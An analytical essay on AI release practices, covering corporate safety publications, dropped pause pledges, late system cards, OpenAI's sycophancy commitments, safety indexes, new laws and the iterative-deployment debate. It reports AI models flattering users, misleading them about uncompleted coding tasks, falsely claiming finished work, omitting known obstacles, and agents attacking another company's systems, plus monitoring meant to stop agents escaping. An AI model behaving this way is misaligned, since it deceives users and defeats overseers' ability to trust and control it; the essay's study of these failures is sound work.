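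Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers can't close such gaps with internal tests alone. Companies want to launch, their testers are mostly adult professionals who may not foresee how a child or a confused older person will use a chatbot, and dependence develops over months, too slowly for a pre-release test to catch. Outside clinicians help testers foresee such use, but they don't remove the pressure to launch or make dependence show up sooner. Williams and Scurrell also cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025. This is weaker evidence of a widening gap, because AI use and press interest also grew over those years.

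### What companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared how much attention researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities give to products in use. They found that only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-stakes risks of deployment, such as medical use, misinformation, persuasion and invented facts, compared with 6% of the universities' papers.

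The team searched OpenAlex, a public database of research, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with terms such as "language model" or "GPT" in the title or abstract. It added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but left out system cards. It credited each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

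The team searched for safety and reliability research by keyword, then had a language model check the matches and sort them into eight categories. The 4% comes from a separate keyword search of titles and abstracts, which matched 67 of 1,527 corporate papers and 217 of 3,578 academic papers.

Those totals include every paper on generative AI, many of which have nothing to do with safety. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16% against 12%. The search found 6 corporate papers and 16 academic ones on sycophancy, persuasion, addictive features and reward hacking, or about 0.4% of each group's output. The share of papers on accuracy was about twice as high for companies as for universities. Companies trailed universities mainly on medicine and misinformation.

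The keywords also miss relevant work. Strauss and colleagues report that no paper in either group covered addiction or forming relationships with chatbots. But their keyword list for behavioural risks includes "addictive" and omits terms such as "emotional dependence", which OpenAI and MIT used in their study of heavy users. The database also apparently lacks the full InstructGPT paper, which has 13,000 citations. One of the paper's tables gives 1,272 corporate papers instead of 1,527, which would raise the share from 4% to 5%.

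We could learn little about the work inside a company from even a perfect count of papers. OpenAI changed GPT-5 by using a sycophancy score as a training signal, which it could do without publishing a paper. Strauss and colleagues themselves cite reports that Google DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Publishing a paper doesn't guarantee a fix either, since Anthropic staff wrote some of the main studies of sycophancy while Anthropic's own models were still sycophantic.

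The count also stops a month before the GPT-4o update. OpenAI has since published its deployment simulation and Anthropic its study of 1.5 million conversations, so the 4% shouldn't be treated as current. The argument about access is less likely to go out of date. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, and publishing what they contain can lead to lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues propose giving vetted researchers limited access to the data, with legal protection for the companies that share it.

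### Pledges to pause, and the conduct of rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause.

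Such a clause could make competition safer or more dangerous. In the earlier two-company example, a company gained 12 by being careless against a careful rival and 10 by staying careful. If the rival responds by relaxing its own precautions, the careless company soon gains only 4, so it would do better to stay careful. But this deters only a company that expects the response. A reckless developer that doesn't expect it can lower the standard for everyone.

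In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangerous abilities. It removed that pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may just take the lead. That argument is serious given the race models, although any company in a close race could use it.

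Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they could support a pause only if other well-resourced companies stop on the same terms.

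Later in 2026, the companies acted more carefully than they had promised to. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while Anthropic was launching a new model, and Anthropic postponed its next training run without waiting for anyone else. Both decisions came after evidence collection for the index ended on 3 June. They are improvements, but outsiders cannot rely on them, because they were voluntary and the companies could decide differently next time.

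The pledges to pause also concern catastrophes, so keeping them would not have stopped the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o. The closest category in OpenAI's framework was persuasion, which OpenAI removed in April 2025, ten days before it finished releasing that update. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and for users instead. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has added manipulation to its framework.

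### Late reports and shorter tests

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Google, OpenAI and xAI promised governments to be open about how they manage severe risks. In 2025, these three each released a prominent model without a system card.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. That explanation would be stronger if Google had limited the model to a small group of testers instead of offering it to the public. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. That reason is defensible for biological weapons but much less so for flattery, which also occurs in less capable models. xAI took six weeks to publish a card for Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for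 dangerous capabilities, but readers couldn't see the results until the card came out.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing. Staff and outside groups sometimes had only days to test a model, compared with up to six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can save a lot of time in testing for known faults, but it helps less in finding unknown ones. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

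OpenAI has since become more open about smaller releases. In May 2025 it started a public web page of safety results, which included GPT-4.1's. In August 2026 it published a system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), on the same day it changed the default model for free ChatGPT users. The April 2025 update of GPT-4o had no system card. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.

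Safety work has also become more expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI acknowledged in November 2026 that its new requirements slow its releases. Most of this work aims to stop agents from escaping or attacking other systems. A company of OpenAI's size could easily afford to spend a similar amount on following up with users a month after they took a chatbot's advice, but no developer has announced such spending.

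### Did OpenAI keep its promise of May 2025?

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, offer some users an optional early trial, and explain known limitations with each update. It also agreed that faults such as hallucination and deception could block a launch.

It kept the promise on testing. Along with sycophancy rates, the GPT-5 card reported large improvements in hallucination and deception. Compared with GPT-4o, the fast version of GPT-5 gave 44% fewer answers with a major factual error. The reasoning version was much less deceptive than its predecessor, o3:

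| Test | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Misleads the user about a coding task it can't complete | 47% | 17% |
| Misleads the user when its browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% |
| Answers as if it could see a missing image | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI had trained the model on similar situations, so its results on these tests are probably somewhat inflated. Such differences are still hard to explain without a real improvement.

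The promise to block launches is harder to check. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI kept it, because the company held that model back partly because of deception. OpenAI has never announced that it stopped a model for flattering users or making them dependent. It may have rejected such versions privately, and the public would not see a version that testing had stopped.

Several releases since then have had faults of this kind, including GPT-5.5's false claims of finished work and GPT-6.2 Astra's omission of known obstacles. OpenAI had promised only to consider each decline as a possible reason to stop a release. A company can keep that promise by discussing the decline and then releasing the model anyway.

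A numerical limit would make the promise testable. If OpenAI had set a maximum score of 0.06 on its sycophancy test, the fast version of GPT-5 would have passed with 0.052 and GPT-4o would have failed with 0.145. OpenAI could also have used the limit to check whether it had done enough to repair the older version of GPT-4o that it restored. It adjusted that version's hidden instructions, but later admitted in the GPT-5 card that such adjustments have less effect than further training.

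When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, it said that current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Publishing a standard before the models meet it lets outsiders measure the models against it. But the Model Spec's rule against flattery did not prevent OpenAI from releasing the overly flattering GPT-4o update.

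### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI. For its index, it collected public documents, test results and questionnaire answers, and arranged them under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company in each area from A to F, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. The table compares the overall results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

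| Company | Overall, summer 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Current harms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) | C | C |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F (0.62) | D- (0.88) | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.87) | D- | C- |
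| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

Six of the seven companies in both editions scored higher in 2026, some only slightly, while xAI's score fell by almost half. The institute has changed some indicators, so small differences mean little. OpenAI had also reached a C+ in the winter edition between these two, but then slipped back.

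The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades for understanding releases. They want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. They couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI that connects a failed test to a release decision, which fits what happened with Grok's image tool.

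The index is a poor measure of sycophancy. It has no indicator for sycophancy or emotional reliance, although one of its benchmarks, TrustLLM, includes some sycophancy questions. Companies also gain credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A reader could judge a chatbot developer careless without considering whether it did either.

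Another index, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures only openness and is compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. The researchers added harder questions and new companies, so the fall overstates the decline in openness. But they say companies now disclose less about how their models are used and what effects they have after release, which is the information an outsider would need to study flattery.

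Gray Swan's tracker, which began in December 2026, comes closer to testing behaviour. Its 17 benchmarks cover manipulative "dark patterns" as well as cheating and hidden instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Zico Kolter, the company's co-founder, hopes it will start a "race to the top". Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's newest model had the lowest cheating rate. Given this connection, a second tester should repeat the comparison, although nothing suggests that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI.

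### Duties in law

Some of these promises are now legal duties. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. A six-week delay like the one for Grok 4's model card could now bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law focuses on catastrophes, defined as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Because the state can now punish companies for breaking their own frameworks, the law also gives them a reason to promise less.

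Another California law deals more directly with emotional harm. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children to take breaks. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Courts will probably have to decide whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot.

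Illinois has passed a law providing for audits. Their value for ordinary users will depend on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework won't object to a flattering chatbot if the framework doesn't mention flattery.

The European Union has the broadest powers. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to change it or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in revenue could owe €600 million. A fine that large would raise λ, the developer's share of the harm, much more than California's fine would.

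The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation among the severe risks that signatories must assess. The code defines this as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. A chatbot that flatters millions of people because it was trained on their thumbs-up ratings does not do so strategically, and the Commission has yet to show whether it would treat such a model as manipulative.

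## The argument for learning from release

Audits, safety frameworks and release tests are all meant to find a model's faults before the public uses it. OpenAI has argued for years that this is only partly possible, and that releasing successive imperfect models and learning from their use helps make later ones safe. It calls this policy iterative deployment.

### The developers' case

The strongest version of the argument is that some faults appear only in use, because nobody can foresee everything that hundreds of millions of people will do with a chatbot, and that these faults do less harm if developers discover them in a weak model than in a powerful one. Supporters add that society needs time to get used to what AI can do, and that releasing models in small steps provides it. They also argue that holding back a useful model hurts the people it would have helped, and that if one developer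 waits, its rivals will release something similar anyway.

OpenAI set out parts of this case in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). In March 2025, its *How we think about safety and alignment* added an argument about how AI progresses. The company had once expected AI to change suddenly from solving toy problems to transforming the world, so it treated early models with "outsized caution". It now expects a series of steps and thinks it can learn from each one about the next, so it argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

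In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out. He continued to make this argument after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026) reports that in November he described such incidents as lessons and said the only known way to make the technology safe was to confront reality.

### Faults that only users found

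OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is good evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss. When the company opened the model to outside developers in June 2020, it worried most about political propaganda. Over the next two years it stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes it hadn't expected or had thought would be rare. Some were advertising dubious medical products, and others were acting out racist fantasies.

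OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it feared that people would use the model to write long misleading articles. A pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater danger. This would have been hard to learn without customers.

GPT-5.4 is a more recent example, because it encouraged emotional reliance more often among real users than OpenAI's tests and replayed conversations had suggested.

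Developers can find other faults without releasing the model. Ajeya Cotra predicted sycophancy before ChatGPT existed, and OpenAI's staff noticed it in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o before the update's release. Replaying conversations would probably have revealed GPT-5.1's habit of using its browser as a calculator. A developer can't excuse faults like these by saying that it had to release the model to find them.

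The argument therefore works much better for unknown faults than for known ones. If a developer already knows that a model flatters people, releasing it can still show how often it does this and what effects the flattery has. But the developer needs to explain why it can't learn that from a small group of informed volunteers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, goes further. Its *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* rejects the idea that developers can study future risks scientifically only by pressing ahead, because researchers can also make predictions from theories based on past observations. Cotra's forecast supports MIRI on this point. But MIRI's reading of OpenAI is a little harsh, because the company also relies on laboratory tests and has said that lessons from earlier models are "useful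 but not definitive" for later ones.

### Cheap failures, and who pays for them

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that developers learn from near misses, as high-reliability organisations do, instead of waiting for severe accidents. That is sensible advice, but a flawed release, unlike a near miss, can harm many people before the developer has learned anything.

It often takes only a small release to expose a fault. If the fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

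1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a developer has about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 conversations and a 95% chance in 30,000. About three of those 30,000 conversations would contain the fault. A release that produced 100 million conversations would also reveal it, but about 10,000 of them would be affected. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations is harder to find, because the developer would need about three million conversations for the same 95% chance.

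Learning from release only works if someone recognises the fault. OpenAI first gave the April 2025 update to a small number of users and measured whether they liked it, which they did. A larger trial with the same measure would have made the company more confident in a faulty update.

Learning from release is also limited by irreversible harm. OpenAI can withdraw a flattering chatbot within days, but that doesn't undo any harm already done to its users. MIRI argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to avoid that. Nobody could learn from such a failure afterwards. OpenAI partly agrees. It says that some future risks may outweigh a model's benefits, and that it may then restrict the model to trusted users or release only the tools the model has developed.

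The most developed version of OpenAI's argument concerns a model that the public couldn't use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI then paused access, wrote new tests, improved the safeguards and let some employees use the model again. This is a good argument for learning from use, but it also shows that a developer can do some of that learning before release.

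OpenAI has a mixed record of applying its lessons to its next releases. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, it wrote tests for sycophancy, and GPT-5 flattered people much less. But encouragement of emotional reliance rose again with GPT-5.4, and the company published its lessons about the internal model in July 2026, the same month its agents attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI seems to have learned the most from its biggest failure. According to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, Altman called the attack the "biggest single redirection" of OpenAI's safeguards and policies. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it moved 25% of its production engineers to security work. A severe incident justifies a larger response, but the case for early release assumes that a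 company will also act on small failures, and OpenAI's earlier warnings did not prevent the attack.

Most of the people harmed while developers learned these lessons had not agreed to the risk. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had failed to contain its experimental systems. OpenAI disputes the allegation. ChatGPT's users had chosen to use a chatbot, but nobody asked them whether they wanted a version that OpenAI's testers had doubts about.

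OpenAI's early practice was better in this respect. GPT-3 and InstructGPT both began as private betas for a limited group of developers. In May 2025, OpenAI promised an early trial that people could also choose to join. Volunteers may not resemble other users, and their consent doesn't cover third parties, but testing on volunteers is fairer than experimenting on everyone.

"Learning from use" can mean that engineers study a failure and repair it, or that they train the next model on how users responded to the last one. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) warns that when users' choices shape later models, those choices act as an "opaque reward function" that may conflict with safety training. The thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update had much the same effect, so learning from users helped cause that fault.

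### Time to adapt, and benefits withheld

Altman argues that society has to contend with each new level of AI capability, and that this takes time. This is a reason to release models in small steps, but not to release each one early, because delaying every model by two months wouldn't make the steps any larger.

People also have to notice a fault before they can adapt to it. They noticed the extravagant flattery of the April 2025 update within days. Milder flattery, like that in the version OpenAI restored and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, is harder to notice. Society can probably adapt more easily to a chatbot that writes students' essays than to one that subtly takes each user's side.

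OpenAI and Brundage, its former policy chief, disagree about what the company's history shows. OpenAI's 2025 statement presents its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 as part of an older way of thinking. Fortune (2025) reports that Brundage accused the company of rewriting its history and argued that the statement tips OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He has a good case on the history, because OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version, looks a lot like iterative deployment.

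The burden of proof matters more than the history. A vague warning from testers never meets a standard of incontrovertible evidence, so a company that sets that standard will overrule its testers nearly every time. Altman's 2026 principles are more careful, at least as written. In them, he promises to be cautious under uncertainty and to loosen limits as evidence accumulates.

A model's benefits are a serious reason to release it. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Altman's view that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, which is hard to reject as a general principle. But the benefit of an update is only how much it improves on the model people would otherwise use. If OpenAI had held back the April 2025 update, people would still have had the previous version of GPT-4o. The argument is stronger for a model that can do something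 valuable for the first time, or for people who have no good alternative.

### If rivals would release anyway

A developer may be right that holding back its model would prevent little harm. Let H be the harm its model would do, s the share of its users who would switch to a rival, and R the harm if all of its users switched. By holding back, the developer prevents

H − s × R

Suppose H = 150 and s = 0.9. If the rival's model is just as harmful, R is also 150 and waiting reduces total harm by only 15. If it is safer and R is 50, waiting reduces total harm by 105. If it is worse and R is 200, waiting increases total harm by 30.

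This claim is about what one company can achieve alone, and it doesn't justify what all of them do together. Suppose five companies have equally harmful models. Each can truthfully say that waiting alone would prevent harm of only 15, but if all five waited, they would prevent 750. Every company can reason this way at once, so the reasoning can't show that the outcome is acceptable, though it does support an agreement or a law that binds all of them.

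To use the argument, a developer also has to know something about R. In November 2026 Altman said he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach was safe, and that "they also don't really know what we're doing". He called the "race dynamic in the fog of war" bad, according to TheWrap. IT之家's *奥尔特曼称 OpenAI 没法让所有人满意，必须平衡 AI 安全与发展* reports that he also called for common safety standards and more openness between companies. If developers know this little about one another, none can be confident that a rival's model would do as much harm as its own.

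A developer that discounts the harm from releasing its model because rivals offer similar ones must also discount the benefits. If 90% of users would switch to a similar product, they would lose little when one company waits.

Anthropic used a version of the argument about rivals when it dropped its pledge to pause. The argument has some merit, because a careful company that falls behind may lose influence over how others behave. But it supports staying close to the leaders, not releasing every update on schedule, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both since accepted delays. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards, which is a better response to competition than each company using the others to justify its own releases.

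### Did RLHF hasten the race?

People who worry about AI risk have had a similar debate about RLHF itself. Some think the research did harm because it made it possible to sell chatbots and so hastened their release. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the research in 2023.

Christiano had expected simple versions of RLHF to have problems, partly because people find it hard to judge the consequences of a model's actions. But he argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder problems until someone has built the basic solution and seen where it fails. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need many of the same technical parts. He also thought RLHF would make it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading the people who oversee them, and Wen and colleagues produced such examples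 a year later.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He believed that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had added around $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano disagreed about the cause, saying that the underlying model had improved since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was easy to use, and that most people hadn't realised how good language models already were. He thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had nearly the same effect.

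Their disagreement narrowed when they discussed numbers. Habryka was counting investment across the whole industry, which he guessed would be $200–500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was 2–5% of the total. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, very advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later, and Habryka's guess was closer to 8–16 weeks, but neither had data that could settle the matter.

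Bing's chatbot may not have been trained with RLHF. Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. Another participant answered that Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF didn't. Microsoft never fully described the training, so the case is weak evidence about whether a viable chatbot needs RLHF.

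InstructGPT is better evidence that safety and sales can improve together. OpenAI began the project as alignment research and wrote that commercial considerations had not originally motivated it. Yet developers "overwhelmingly" preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. It kept to the task, didn't need such careful prompting and invented fewer facts. Developers' preference for it supports Habryka's view that the training had commercial value. That preference doesn't show how much of the value came from RLHF, because InstructGPT also learned from example answers, the method Christiano thought would work nearly as well.

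OpenAI warned in the same post that safety and usefulness will sometimes conflict. More powerful systems may take longer to check, which costs the developer sales. A product can also please its user while harming society, as automated copywriting might by filling the internet with poor text. Flattery can harm the same user it pleases. RLHF made chatbots ready to sell by removing faults that customers disliked, but it left or strengthened some that they enjoyed.

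Christiano's final defence was that others would have developed RLHF once it became profitable. Habryka objected that people had also defended the research by saying it might not happen without them. Christiano answered that doing it early gave safety researchers a head start before companies cared. This answer is consistent and a reasonable defence of research done in 2017, but it doesn't apply to releasing a product with a known fault. Christiano himself allowed that someone could reasonably see OpenAI's release of ChatGPT as destructive.

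### Comparisons with other industries

OpenAI compares its safeguards to those in aerospace and nuclear power, where an accident happens only if several layers of defence all fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares layered safeguards to infectious disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce risk although none is fully effective alone. If two independent checks each miss 10% of faults, 1% get past both.

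Training and the A/B test for the GPT-4o update both relied on users' approval, so they were not independent checks. If two checks each miss 10% of faults, 1% get through when the checks are independent, but 8% get through when the second misses 80% of the faults that the first missed. A test of whether the answers are true, or whether users still think the advice was good a month later, would add more protection than another measure of approval.

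Aviation and nuclear power also use safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it is working towards them, but that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings new complexity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. It is easier to make a safety case for a known fault, since the developer can already describe it and often measure it.

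*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a practical method that software companies use, staged rollouts with automatic rules for accepting or reversing an update. In a shadow rollout, the new version processes real requests but users don't see its answers. In a canary rollout, a small share of users gets the new version first. The developer also checks each update against a collection of past failures.

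A canary rollout with a limit on sycophancy could have stopped the GPT-4o update while few people were using it. Such checks slow improvement, so the survey suggests strict checks for AI that can take high-impact actions and looser ones for assistants that can only read. Under that rule, a chatbot that only talks would probably get the looser checks, even though GPT-4o only talked with the users who became delusional.
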